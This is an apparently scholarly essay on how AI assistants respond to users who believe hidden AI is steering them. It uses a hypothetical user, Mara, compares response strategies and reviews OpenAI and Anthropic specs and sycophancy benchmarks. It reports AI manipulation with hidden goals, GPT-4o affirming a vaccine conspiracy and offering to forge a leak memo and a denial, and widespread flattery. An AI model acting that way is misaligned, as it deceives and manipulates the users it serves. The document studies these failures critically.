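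According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers disagree about where legitimate influence ends. Selective honesty is a difficult case. Suppose the assistant explains recommendation software to Mara but leaves out that the platform uses her chats to choose stories, because it expects her to misunderstand this. Everything it tells her is true, but she can't take the omitted fact into account. This seems close enough to manipulation that an assistant should avoid it.

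*Interpersonal Manipulation* describes an influential account on which a manipulator tries to make someone violate what the manipulator regards as the norms for belief, desire or emotion. This account is hard to apply to an assistant because it depends on intentions, and it is hard to say what a language model regards as a norm. People judging an assistant can more easily examine its methods and its developer's instructions.

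Results alone don't show whether an assistant has respected a user's autonomy. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Others talked to a model that also had a hidden goal but was given no such instructions and was told not to deceive them. A third group read one-sided information cards. In the experiments on public policy, a language model acting as judge found manipulative tactics, most often appeals to fear or guilt and attacks on outsiders, in 30.3 percent of the first model's replies and 8.8 percent of the second's. Both models changed more people's beliefs than the cards did, but there was no significant difference between the two, so measuring only belief change would have missed the large difference in how they treated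 people. In finance and health, the instructions to manipulate did have a larger effect on some measures. Even the second model concealed its goal, so it did not meet the study's definition of rational persuasion.

Paternalism is a different issue, because it concerns why someone interferes and whether they ask first. In *Epistemic Paternalism*, Ahlstrom-Vij (2013) defends interfering with people's inquiry for their own epistemic good without consulting them. Courts do something like this when they keep a defendant's criminal record from a jury that might give it too much weight. The argument starts from overconfidence. People readily see why others need help with their reasoning but rarely see that they need it themselves, so those who would benefit most are unlikely to ask.

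This describes Mara rather well, but it also describes anyone who might try to correct her. *Science communication, paternalism, and spillovers* argues that justified epistemic paternalism requires an unusually strong epistemic position, which most would-be paternalists lack. An assistant that has found yesterday's copy of a headline is in a strong position to judge when the headline appeared, but a weak one to judge whether the company that built the assistant is hiding an incident. The company also has an interest in the answer. The case for paternalism is therefore weakest for the claims that would most embarrass the company.

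### The case for restraint

An argument that the assistant should leave Mara's beliefs alone might go like this:

1. Adults are entitled to form their own beliefs.
2. An assistant interferes with this when it tries to persuade people who haven't asked it to.
3. The interference is more serious when a billion people use the same system.
4. An assistant should therefore do only what its user asks.

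Few people would reject the first premise. The second is weaker, because people's entitlement to form their own beliefs doesn't include an entitlement never to hear an objection. If a friend tells Mara why she is probably wrong, she has more to think about, but she can still decide that the reasons are bad and carry on as before.

An assistant may be more persuasive than a friend, though. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI could beat skilled human persuaders. Some models were more accurate than the humans and others far less, and a rapid stream of claims may leave people unable to work out what matters. Mara's freedom to reject a reason is worth less if she can't evaluate it. AI's advantage was much smaller months later, so the paper suggests that AI's influence may depend on how often people talk to it, and Mara talks to her assistant most evenings.

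The second premise also assumes that an assistant exerts no influence when it isn't arguing. Its agreement has already influenced Mara, and its silence may too, since she could take it as consent. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, warns that models can keep seeming agreeable and persuasive while the quality of their arguments varies. A developer also can't ensure restraint just by leaving persuasion out of the instructions. In *Emergent Persuasion* (2025), a model trained further on examples of persuasion about harmless topics became more inclined to persuade people about controversial and harmful ones without being told to.

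The worry about scale is more serious. Suppose a cover-up is real, and 1,000 independent advisers each talk to 1,000 people who suspect it. If every adviser has a 10 percent chance of wrongly dismissing the suspicion, about 100,000 people will get bad advice. If a single assistant with the same error rate gives all million people the same answer, the expected number misled is still 100,000, but there is a 10 percent chance that it misleads everyone, which would leave few people to press the matter. Real assistants vary their answers, so the danger is smaller, but one mistaken friend could not mislead that many people at all.

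*AI out-persuades expert humans* adds that the suppliers of persuasive AI could gain influence even if everyone had equal access to it. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) raises a similar concern about nudges, which are small changes to how people encounter a choice. If applied broadly enough, nudges could become a way to guide whole populations by technique alone.

But a system that agrees with a billion people also influences them, so its scale doesn't justify agreement. Scale is a reason to give people reasons they can check elsewhere and to keep unrequested persuasion short. The assistant can still disagree. If Mara asks whether the headline was meant for her, an honest no answers her question. If she hasn't asked, the assistant can mention that it disagrees without continuing to argue.

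### Cognitive infiltration

In *Conspiracy Theories: Causes and Cures* (2009), Sunstein and Vermeule came close to the opposite view. They thought that people who believe false and harmful conspiracy theories usually suffer from a "crippled epistemology", meaning that they have very few relevant sources of information. Such people need not be mentally ill, or even irrational given what they hear.

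If a government ignores such a theory, believers can say that it has no answer, but a rebuttal may give the theory publicity and make it look worth discussing. Sunstein and Vermeule recommended rebutting more theories, so that each rebuttal would attract less notice. They also recommended "cognitive infiltration" of extremist groups, in which government agents or their allies would join chat rooms and meetings and raise doubts about the group's facts and logic. They might do this openly, as some State Department officials already did on Islamist websites, or anonymously and even under false identities.

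This argument has some merit. A few believers do act violently, as the Oklahoma City bombers did, and a group whose members hear only each other could benefit from a dissenting voice. Mara's sources are also limited if she discusses her theory mainly with an agreeable assistant. Someone who accepts Sunstein and Vermeule's argument might want that assistant to steer her gently towards doubt without telling her.

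Coady (2018), in *Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule on Conspiracy Theories*, objects that officials would be conspiring to stop people from believing that officials conspire. Targets who found out would correctly believe in one more conspiracy. Sunstein and Vermeule argue that governments in open societies can't usually keep secrets for long, which gives them reason to expect discovery. They concede that exposure might entrench the theory and bring suspicion on any genuine member who raised doubts, but they add that mutual distrust might usefully disrupt the group.

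Coady also objects that they assume a well-motivated government. His counterexample is COINTELPRO, an FBI programme that infiltrated and discredited civil rights and anti-war groups and tried to drive Martin Luther King to suicide. Activists exposed it by burgling an FBI office. Sunstein later presented infiltration as one option among several and said it must comply with the law, but Coady sees no reason to rely on that assurance.

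Coady's criticism of secret infiltration is persuasive, but it is much weaker against officials who say whom they work for, an option he largely passes over. Sunstein and Vermeule feared that committed believers would dismiss such officials from the start. Experiments with AI have since weakened this reason for secrecy, because telling people that the AI would try to change their minds did not detectably reduce its effect.

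Secretly correcting hidden-AI narratives is worse than risky because it can make them partly true. Suppose a company instructs its assistant to plant doubts in users like Mara and to move pages about hidden AI down its search results, without telling them. An undisclosed side of an AI system would then be steering what she reads and believes, which is an important part of what she claims. Her reasons for the claim might still be poor, but the assistant could no longer honestly tell her that nothing of the kind was happening.

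The secret would probably get out, too. If a million users each had a one in 100,000 chance of exposing it, the chance of at least one doing so would be above 99.99 percent. Exposure would also reduce trust in the assistant's honest replies, because users couldn't tell which replies it had chosen for their effect.

In April 2025, moderators of the Reddit forum r/changemyview revealed that University of Zurich researchers had used AI bots on the forum to study whether AI could change people's views. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that the bots had posted more than a thousand comments, some under invented identities such as a trauma counsellor and a survivor of sexual assault. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university stood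 by its approval of the study but said the lead researcher had received a warning.

### A user who is right

Before the announcement, a regular on that forum might have told an assistant that machines were posing as people there to change members' minds. If this sounded like a conspiracy theory to the assistant, it might have asked how he was sleeping and never looked at the comments he had saved. It would have treated him as irrational even though he was right.

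The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls this sort of wrong testimonial injustice, which occurs when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than they deserve. One of her examples is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury won't believe a Black man. Coady applies the idea to people labelled conspiracy theorists, and says the label can amount to gaslighting because it makes them doubt their own sanity. *A Relational Account of Intellectual Autonomy* (2019) helps explain why this matters for autonomy by arguing that people need a sense of their standing as equal members of the community of inquirers. The forum user might stop trusting his own judgment just when it was working well.

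Testimonial injustice requires a prejudice, so Coady goes too far if he means that disbelief is usually unjust. Mara's steering claim is improbable whoever makes it. The assistant can give it a low probability and still believe her account of what she saw. It might check for prejudice by asking whether it would dismiss the same evidence from a professor or a company's security team. Credibility also depends on the particular claim, so a mistake about the headline is no reason to dismiss a leaked document that Mara brings the following week.

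### Three hard cases

Suppose the assistant shows Mara a copy of the headline from the afternoon before her chat, and her confidence in the steering claim falls from 80 percent to 40. Now suppose it instead gets her to 40 percent by saying that truly perceptive people outgrow such theories and telling a touching story about a woman who did. She ends up equally close to the truth. But if the headline had turned out to be newer than the chat, it would have raised her confidence. The flattering story would have lowered it even if she had been right, and another assistant could use the same method to restore her old belief next month.

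Tweedt's *Autonomous knowledge* reviews a book in which J. Adam Carter argues that knowledge requires autonomy, so a belief must come about through the person and not through compulsion by an external device. Flattery isn't compulsion, but the reply to Mara that relies on it gives her much less of a part in changing her own mind. The assistant can still be warm. Sunstein and Vermeule cite research suggesting that people give up a belief more easily if someone first affirms their competence or character. The assistant could truthfully tell Mara that it was sensible to note the time of the headline, and then rely on the evidence to persuade her.

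In another conversation, Mara writes, "Do not argue, just help me write this up." *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026) found that when users state a belief based on a false claim, models often check the claim without acknowledging the belief. The assistant should help Mara, because she knows it may disagree and is entitled to a well-written account of her own views. It might say once, in a sentence, that it doesn't think anyone placed the headline for her and that it will write the piece as her account.

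Without this sentence, a polished draft may look like approval. Mara could fairly object that she didn't ask even for this, but one sentence imposes little on her. After that, the assistant should keep what she observed separate from what she inferred and add no new details to the story. It also shouldn't make her case sound weaker than she made it, because that would be secretly correcting her through the edits. The researchers who studied stated beliefs warn that an instruction to stop unwanted fact-checking could also suppress legitimate corrections. Mara's request rules out a debate over the draft, but it doesn't oblige the assistant to hide its view if she later asks for it, or to help her publicly accuse her sister of working for the hidden intelligence.

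Finally, Mara may want only sources that support her view. Matheson thinks that autonomous people control both what they investigate and how, so this is her choice to make. Adding opposing documents for her own good without telling her would be paternalistic, because it would overrule that choice. Telling her that the list is one-sided doesn't limit what she can read, and it lets her choose knowingly.

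### Conditions for acceptable influence

These cases suggest conditions an assistant should meet when it tries to change a user's mind, whatever its developer's rules on volunteering corrections.

The assistant should be open about its aim, though openness offers less protection than one might hope. In the shopping experiment reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61.2 percent of people chose a sponsored product when an AI promoted it in conversation, compared with 22.4 percent when a conventional search page displayed such products prominently. The paper concludes that the kinds of disclosure online shops now use seem insufficient to make this persuasion visible. So an assistant can announce its aim and still manipulate people. Openness is still necessary, because Mara can't ask for a second opinion about an attempt to persuade her if she doesn't know about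 it.

The assistant should give Mara reasons she can check. Most people won't check them, and false claims also persuaded people in experiments. Some relevant facts about AI companies are secret, so nobody outside the companies can check them. The assistant can make checking more likely by offering one or two strong reasons instead of twenty, including one that takes a minute to confirm, such as a newspaper's publication time. A researcher who reads the conversation later can also check the reasons, even if Mara never does.

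Mara needs to know how confident the assistant is in a claim before she can weigh it, and false certainty would hide this from her. Stating uncertainty may still backfire with a committed believer, who could hear "very improbable" as an admission that the belief might be right. Models can also be wrong about how certain they should be. It helps if the assistant says which claim it is unsure about.

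Mara should also be able to drop the subject without losing the assistant's help. Ahlstrom-Vij's argument counts against this condition, because the people who most need correcting may be the quickest to change the subject. But persistence can also do harm. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, read transcripts from the 2024 experiments and found participants who resisted angrily. One told the AI, "I can't argue with a computer." Wardle and colleagues suspect that such conversations may reinforce some people's beliefs, although the transcripts can't establish this. Mara can close the chat anyway, and she is more likely to return to the evidence if the assistant didn't keep pressing it on her. Immediate danger to her or someone else may justify more persistence.

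The last condition is that the assistant apply the same standards to claims that would embarrass its maker as to any others, which addresses the worry about one company steering many people. It should be as ready to increase a user's suspicion when it is too low as to reduce it when it is too high. Users can't verify this from their own conversations, and the company that trains the assistant is a poor judge of its fairness. Outsiders could test it by submitting matched claims about the maker and a competitor, with equally good evidence for each. An assistant that dismissed everything would pass that test, so the testers should also include claims that later proved true, and give the assistant only the evidence available before they were confirmed.

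## Response strategies compared

The conditions for acceptable influence rule out flattery and concealment, but an assistant that meets them still has to decide what to write when Mara says a headline was meant for her. Eight strategies cover most of what assistants do and what people recommend. This section compares them by whether what the assistant says follows the evidence and whether it leaves Mara able to judge for herself. The comparison uses the steering claim, where the strategies differ most.

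| Strategy | Does it follow the evidence? | Can Mara still judge for herself? | How her narrative can absorb it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assent | No | Less well, because she thinks she has a second witness | It counts as confirmation |
| Neutral reflection | It asserts nothing | Yes, but she has nothing new to go on | The assistant agrees but may not say so |
| Flat denial | Yes, but it gives no reasons | Only by deciding whether to trust the assistant | A hidden intelligence would deny it |
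| Refusing the topic | It asserts nothing | Yes, but with less information | Someone has forbidden the subject |
| Direct counterevidence | Yes, if it is accurate | Yes, if she can check it | Someone has tampered with the source |
| Questions | Yes, unless they are leading | Yes | She names a result that nobody could obtain |
| Separate claims with a confidence for each | Yes, if the confidence is about right | Yes | The true claim vouches for the others |
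| An outside test agreed in advance | Yes | Yes | The intelligence noticed the test |

### Replies that bring no evidence

Assent is the correct response to Mara's claim about a stronger model, but when a claim is doubtful, assent can quickly turn into elaboration. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues tested ChatGPT on simulated users, one of whom suspected a conspiracy about vaccines. GPT-4o told this user, "You're not imagining a conspiracy", and offered to write a fictional whistleblower's memo as a thought experiment. It then remarked that the memo "looks and reads like a real internal leak" and suggested adding a fake official denial, so ChatGPT would have written both the leak and the cover-up.

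A neutral reflection is a good way to begin, because Mara can correct the assistant if it has misunderstood her. But if she asks what the assistant thinks and gets another summary of her own view, she has to guess, and after months of agreement she will probably guess that it still agrees. Sympathy without evidence also seems to change few minds. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, an AI that relied on feelings and stories lowered belief about a third as much as one that used facts.

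A flat denial gives Mara only the assistant's word, which is weak evidence on this subject. If the assistant denies her whole story, it also denies the part that is true.

Refusing the topic avoids that mistake, but it looks like censorship. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* quotes an earlier version of OpenAI's guidelines: "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda". Refusal also leaves Mara without the ordinary explanation for her headlines, and she may look for a forum or another assistant that will talk to her. There seems to be little direct evidence on how refusals affect believers, so it is hard to say how often this happens. Refusing a particular task is more defensible. The assistant can decline to write a public accusation against Mara's sister and still discuss why Mara suspects her.

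### Counterevidence and questions

Direct counterevidence has the best experimental support of the eight strategies, although none of the experiments was designed for people who suspect the AI itself. It works best on specific claims, such as the claim that a headline copied last night's chat. If the assistant finds a copy of the headline from before the chat, Mara can still answer that someone altered the newspaper's archive. But that answer adds an assumption, and the assistant can ask what supports it besides her need to explain the earlier copy.

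Asking what would change Mara's mind is one of several methods that leave most of the reasoning to the other person. In Socratic questioning, which cognitive therapists use, the therapist asks what supports a thought and what else might explain it. The philosopher Peter Boghossian popularised street epistemology for conversations with religious believers. The questioner first asks how confident someone is in a belief, then examines whether their reasons justify that much confidence. In motivational interviewing, which comes from the treatment of drinking problems, the counsellor listens for the client's own doubts and encourages the client to say more about them.

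Motivational interviewing suits Mara if she sometimes wonders whether she is just tired, but the assistant has little to draw on if she has no doubts. Most of the evidence for it also concerns changes in behaviour, such as drinking less, which can happen without any change in beliefs about the world. Street epistemology requires only that she discuss her reasons, and believers became less convinced after a chatbot used a version of it.

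A badly chosen question can make things worse. "What do you think it wants from you?" invites Mara to invent a motive, which extends the story even though the assistant has added nothing itself. "Isn't it more likely that you're tired?" is an assertion phrased as a question. The assistant should ask about the evidence, not the hidden intelligence's character. It should also give its opinion when she asks for it, since only asking questions would conceal what it thinks.

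### Stated confidence and agreed tests

An assistant that separates Mara's claims can agree with one and reject another in the same reply. She may take "you're right about the stronger model" as support for her other claims. Explaining why being right about the model is almost no evidence about her headlines can prevent some of this. Giving a rough probability also helps, because people interpret "very unlikely" in very different ways, and Mara might take it to mean one chance in five. The case for this strategy rests more on probability theory than on experiments. Agreeing with the true claim may make her more willing to listen to the rest of the reply, but that is a guess.

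An outside test goes further, because the result doesn't come from the assistant. In December 2024 an American pastor, Will Duffy, took several flat-earth advocates and some of their critics to Antarctica to see whether the summer sun stays up for 24 hours. The usual flat-earth maps rule this out, but the sun stayed up. Jeran Campanella, a well-known flat-earth broadcaster, admitted on the spot that he had been wrong about the sun. Other believers, watching from home, called the footage fake. One publicised trip can't show how often such tests work, and people who agree to go may be unusually open-minded. But it does show that the same result can persuade one believer while others dismiss it, and an assistant can't expect much more than that from a test.

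### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish descriptions of how they want their assistants to behave. OpenAI reorganised its description, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Anthropic wrote its document, *Claude's Constitution*, mainly for Claude to read.

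The two documents set much the same standard for honesty. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, under the Spec, models should be truthful about what they know, do and are uncertain about. An assistant that follows this cannot tell Mara that her laboratory has no secrets. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* add that an August 2026 revision clarified how to handle false or unsupported premises. Mara introduces such a premise whenever she asks what the intelligence wants from her.

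Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* sets "high standards of honesty" for Claude. A separate summary, *Claude's Constitution*, lists these as being truthful and calibrated, avoiding deception and manipulation, and avoiding "epistemic cowardice", which means giving vague answers to avoid controversy. The assistant needs calibration when it states how confident it is in each of Mara's claims. Under the rule against cowardice, it should not respond to her direct questions with repeated neutral reflections.

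OpenAI's Model Spec sets explicit limits on helping people think. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its passage on user intent and reflection, which says that GPT may point out information or consequences a user has overlooked, but should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as the user's decision. The passage's example is an angry email that the user may regret. Applied to Mara, it would let the assistant show her an older copy of the headline, but not secretly steer her away from her theory because she might later be grateful.

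Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should also protect people's epistemic autonomy and influence them by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument. It should not give Anthropic's interests special weight when advising people, which is particularly relevant to hidden-AI narratives because the truth may embarrass the company that trained the assistant.

Mowshowitz sees the two documents growing further apart, with OpenAI relying on rules of action and Anthropic on character and virtue. Outsiders can test whether a model obeyed a rule more easily than whether it showed good character, but Mara mixes truth, uncertainty and error in ways that no list of rules covers. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. An example in which the user is right about one secret and wrong about another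 would teach more.

The companies also tell their models how to respond to users who may be losing touch with reality. In October 2025, OpenAI extended the Model Spec's section on self-harm to cover delusions and mania, and asked models to acknowledge feelings without reinforcing inaccurate ideas. The 2026 revision removed most of the Spec's detailed style guidance, but OpenAI didn't mention removing the guidance on delusions and mania in its release note, so it probably still applies. In system prompts published in 2025, Anthropic told Claude to avoid reinforcing delusional beliefs and to share its concerns openly, without sugar-coating them or talking down to the person.

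Taken alone, OpenAI's wording would allow an assistant to sympathise with Mara and never disagree, since that reinforces nothing directly, whereas Anthropic's wording requires it to voice disagreement. The Spec's honesty requirement reduces this difference. OpenAI also has a rule that Anthropic's prompts cover less directly. Since October 2025, a section called "Respect real-world ties" has discouraged language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. The section has root-level authority, the highest in the Spec, so Mara could not override it by asking the assistant to help her cut off her sister.

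These documents describe how the companies intend their models to behave. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### How assistants have scored

Spiral-Bench, a test that the researcher Sam Paech released in summer 2025, tries to measure this behaviour. The language model Kimi K2 plays an impressionable user in 30 conversations of 20 turns each, on subjects that include conspiracies, AI consciousness and the user's own grand theories. GPT-5 grades each of the tested model's replies for behaviours such as pushing back, calming the user, flattering them and reinforcing a delusion. The Decoder reported the first scores.

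Kirgis and colleagues reran 14 of these conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5, and also had two research assistants grade each one. They used both ChatGPT, copying in every message by hand as an ordinary user would, and the API, which programs use to reach a model. Most researchers test only the API because it is faster and cheaper.

OpenAI gave a figure in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), after working with more than 170 mental health experts. Willison quotes another from an Anthropic report on how people ask Claude for personal guidance.

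| Model | When | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and o3 | Summer 2025 | Spiral-Bench | More than 86 points, the safest scores |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Summer 2025 | Spiral-Bench | 22.4 points |
| GPT-5's chat model | Mid-August 2025 | 14 conversations, API | About ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful |
| GPT-5's chat model | Early October 2025 | 14 conversations, API | More helpful than harmful, by a similar factor |
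| GPT-5 Instant | About October 2025 | 14 conversations, ChatGPT | A third as much harmful behaviour as GPT-4o |
| ChatGPT's default GPT-5 model | After an update on 3 October 2025 | OpenAI's own evaluation | 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of OpenAI's standard |
| Claude, version not given | Quoted in May 2026 | Anthropic's own count | Sycophancy in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% about relationships |

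OpenAI sold more than one model under the name GPT-5, which may explain why the two summer results seem to conflict. The high score probably came from a version that reasons at length before answering, and the poor one from the quicker chat model.

The change between August and October is more striking because Kirgis and colleagues were testing nominally the same model. Differences in how the two teams ran the test probably don't explain it, since GPT-4o's results through the API hardly changed over the same period. OpenAI had updated GPT-5 Instant on 3 October to respond better to people in distress, which may well account for the reversal. Whatever the cause, a score from August would have been a very poor guide to the model people were using in October.

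API scores can also be misleading about what users see. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, and it was 40 times as likely to suggest outside help in ChatGPT as through the API. GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in ChatGPT than through the API, but the difference was smaller.

Even there, GPT-5 averaged nearly one sycophantic act per reply and flattered users more often than it pushed back. Its escalation score averaged only 0.28 per turn, on a scale that weights each act from 1 to 3, but the standard deviation between conversations was 0.44, so a few conversations were much worse than the average. GPT-4o's suggestions to seek help peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's increased during the conversation and peaked near the end.

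The choice of simulated user also affects the ranking. *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025) found that Claude 4 Sonnet did well with the paper's own set of characters, though it had done poorly on Spiral-Bench that August. The human graders often disagreed, with a correlation of only 0.41 between their turn-by-turn ratings of individual behaviours. This disagreement may explain some of the smaller differences between models, but not a tenfold one.

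OpenAI's percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how often replies fell short before the update, and the company set the standard itself. Anthropic's figure is better in that it comes from real conversations. Spirituality is also fairly close to some hidden-AI narratives, such as James's attempt to free a digital God from its prison.

A high score on any of these tests would not show that an assistant handles Mara well. The graders looked for pushback, calming, redirection and referrals, but had no category for agreeing with the true part of a mixed story or proposing a way to check the rest, so an assistant could score well by being cautious about everything. Kirgis and colleagues also describe a conversation in which GPT-5 urged the simulated user to get help until the user agreed to call a crisis line. The user then claimed to be in an ambulance, and later in hospital, while apparently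 still typing. GPT-5 gave good advice but went along with the story after it stopped making sense.

OpenAI also retired GPT-4o and GPT-5 Instant from ChatGPT in February 2026, but flattery has not disappeared. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* records a change on 29 October 2026 to make GPT-6 less flattering for free users, while the main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers stayed the same.

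### A conversation with Mara

Suppose Mara writes one evening, "They have a stronger model, it got out, and now it talks to me through the headlines and through you. Don't bother denying it." A good reply might be:

"You're right that AI companies have stronger models than the ones they sell. OpenAI has described one. I don't know whether a model escaped at this laboratory. It has happened elsewhere, and an incident report, a log or an account from an organisation the model broke into would make me think it had happened here. I don't believe anyone is signalling to you through the headlines. I'd put the chance well below 1 percent, because software that chooses headlines based on what you read would show you the same ones. I agreed with you about this in earlier chats, and I shouldn't have."

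The assistant starts with the claim that is true, so Mara can see that it isn't rejecting everything she says. For the escape claim, it names evidence that could exist and that she could recognise. When it disagrees about the headlines, it gives a number and a reason, and she can argue with either. The last sentence matters because she may remember the earlier agreement and take it for an accidental confession. The assistant should include that sentence only if it can see the earlier chats or Mara has told it about them.

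Mara answers, "That's exactly what it would make you say."

"It might be," the assistant replies. "My saying no proves very little, and neither would my saying yes, because I couldn't see a system like that even if it existed. So let's find a test that doesn't depend on me. If you're right, what should happen in your feed that wouldn't happen if you're wrong?"

The assistant would be making a mistake if it defended its own sincerity here, since Mara can't check it. Instead, it concedes this so that the argument no longer depends on its sincerity, and points out that she couldn't check a confession either, before she tries to get one. It then asks her for a prediction. If she can't think of one, it can offer an example, but a prediction in her own words will be harder for her to disown.

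She does have one: "Whatever I talk to you about at night is in the headlines by morning. Always."

This claim is much more specific than the steering claim, and the assistant can suggest a ten-day test. Each evening Mara writes two ordinary topics on a card, such as lighthouses and beekeeping, and tosses a coin to choose one. She discusses that topic with the assistant and doesn't type or search for the other one anywhere. The next morning a friend looks at the first 50 headlines in her feed and decides which topic they fit better. Mara chooses the friend, who must not know how the coin landed.

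The coin matters because neither Mara nor the assistant can then pick a topic that was already in the news. The friend matters because Mara would probably find lighthouses in almost anything if she knew she was looking for them. If her chats have no effect on the headlines, the friend should be right about half the time. If Mara is right, "always" should mean nearly every time, say 95 percent to allow for an occasional slip. Treating the mornings as independent gives these chances:

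| Mornings on which the friend picks the right topic | Chance if Mara is right | Chance if her chats have no effect | What they agree it will mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or 10 | 91.4% | 1.1% | Her chats are reaching her feed |
| 7 or 8 | 8.5% | 16.1% | Nothing is settled |
| 6 or fewer | 0.1% | 82.8% | Her prediction was wrong |

Before they start, the assistant should tell Mara that a result of nine or ten would not prove that an intelligence is signalling to her. Advertising software that uses her chats would produce the same result, and should be investigated first. But the assistant should also promise to admit that she has found something real if she gets that result. Mara keeps the agreed meanings on paper in her own handwriting, because a new chat may not contain them and she may not trust the assistant's memory.

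The test has a fixed end so that the person doesn't keep watching the headlines indefinitely. Even ten days could harm someone who is frightened or hardly sleeping, and an assistant would need to respond differently to signs of illness.

Ten days later Mara reports that her friend was right five times. "It knew we were testing it," she writes, "so it hid."

The assistant might reply, "You told me it always used your words, and we agreed that six or fewer would count against that. I think it does. I can't rule out something that hides whenever anyone looks, but it would look the same as nothing being there, and I don't see a reason to believe in it. You don't have to agree, and we can talk about something else if you like."

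In this reply, the assistant compares Mara's new explanation with what she wrote on the paper, without accusing her of bad faith. It also admits that the test could not rule out an intelligence that hides from tests. If Mara had been 80 percent sure of her prediction and had never considered that the intelligence might hide, the result should have lowered her confidence to below 1 percent. If an eighth of her belief had been in an intelligence that would hide, her confidence should still have fallen from 80 percent to about a third, nearly all of it now in the hiding version. If she says she expected it to hide all along, then the test could never have supported her, and she had no reason to predict a match every morning.

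The assistant offers to drop the subject because another argument is unlikely to add anything. It has given its view and its reason, and the user can reread both when she is less disappointed.

### When the test settles nothing

A count of seven or eight would have been inconclusive. That result is about half as likely if Mara is right as it is if her chats have no effect, so it should lower an 80 percent belief in her claim to about 68 percent. They could run the test again, but they should agree on that beforehand and count both runs. If Mara could repeat the test 20 times and keep the best result, she would have about a 19 percent chance of getting a nine or ten by luck.

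Designing a new test for an intelligence that hides would also be unwise. Mara could explain each failure by giving the intelligence another ability, and each new experiment would suggest that the idea deserved testing. The assistant can ask once whether a hiding intelligence would cause anything she could observe that ordinary software wouldn't. If she can't name anything, the assistant should tell her that nothing she could observe would support this version of the idea, and offer to revisit the question if she thinks of something.

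The escape claim may stay unsettled for a better reason, which is that the laboratory holds any evidence there is, so Mara can't run that test at home. The assistant can give her its estimate, tell her what would raise or lower it, and suggest a date to look again, perhaps when an outside evaluator is due to report. It shouldn't treat her as unreasonable for staying suspicious in the meantime, or present its estimate as more than a rough judgment.

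Mara still has to decide what to do while the question is open. The assistant can help her compare what she would lose with each choice if she turned out to be wrong. She would lose very little by turning off personalised news, which makes sense even if only ordinary software is choosing her headlines. Cutting off her sister would be a serious loss and harder to undo.

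## When the narrative may be a delusion

The ten-day headline test was suitable only if Mara was well enough to run it. An assistant can't take that for granted, so it has to consider whether a hidden-AI narrative is a conspiracy belief, which evidence can often weaken, or a delusion, which may call for a different kind of help.

### How delusions differ from conspiracy beliefs

*An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions of delusion in psychiatry's two main manuals, the American DSM-5-TR and the World Health Organization's ICD-11. Both require the belief to stay fixed despite conflicting evidence, and ICD-11 also requires that the person's culture not treat it as normal. An older edition of the American manual required the belief to be false as well, but the current one doesn't. Fixity alone can't make a belief a delusion, because a strongly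 self-sealing conspiracy belief is fixed too.

Pierre is a psychiatrist who treats people in hospital for psychosis, a state in which someone loses touch with reality and may have delusions or hallucinations. In *When Are Conspiracy Beliefs Pathological?* (2025), he is confident that delusions can usually be told apart from conspiracy beliefs. Delusions are false and usually about the believer, whereas conspiracy beliefs are usually about world events and sometimes turn out to be true. Surveys show that most people believe at least one conspiracy theory, so it would be odd to treat such beliefs as symptoms. His earlier paper, *Conspiracy Theory Belief* (2023), adds two more marks of a delusion: the believer is strongly convinced, and hardly anyone else shares the belief.

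*Are conspiracy theorists psychotic?* likewise reports that a person with paranoid delusions is almost always the only target of the supposed plot and usually the only one who believes in it. According to *Is it pathological to believe conspiracy theories?*, delusions typically come with distress and isolation, while conspiracy beliefs seldom cause distress and can bring believers closer together.

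| | Typical conspiracy belief | Typical paranoid delusion | Mara's steering claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixity | Firm, but evidence often weakens it | Evidence does not change it | She explained away one failed test |
| Subject | Events in the world | The believer | Mara herself |
| Who shares it | Many people | Hardly anyone | Her assistant seemed to, for months |
| Distress | Usually little | Common | Not known |
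| Daily life | Usually goes on as before | Often suffers | Not known |

AI assistants make some of these marks harder to use. Mara's belief is about herself, but recommendation software does respond to her. Almost anyone can now find agreement with an unusual belief, from an agreeable chatbot or from strangers whose chatbots write about spirals. Agreement may also hide distress. *Assumed shared belief about conspiracy theories in social networks protects paranoid individuals* found that paranoid people could hold conspiracy beliefs without distress if they assumed their friends shared them. If an assistant's agreement has the same effect, Mara could seem calm while her belief became more fixed, though nobody appears to have tested this.

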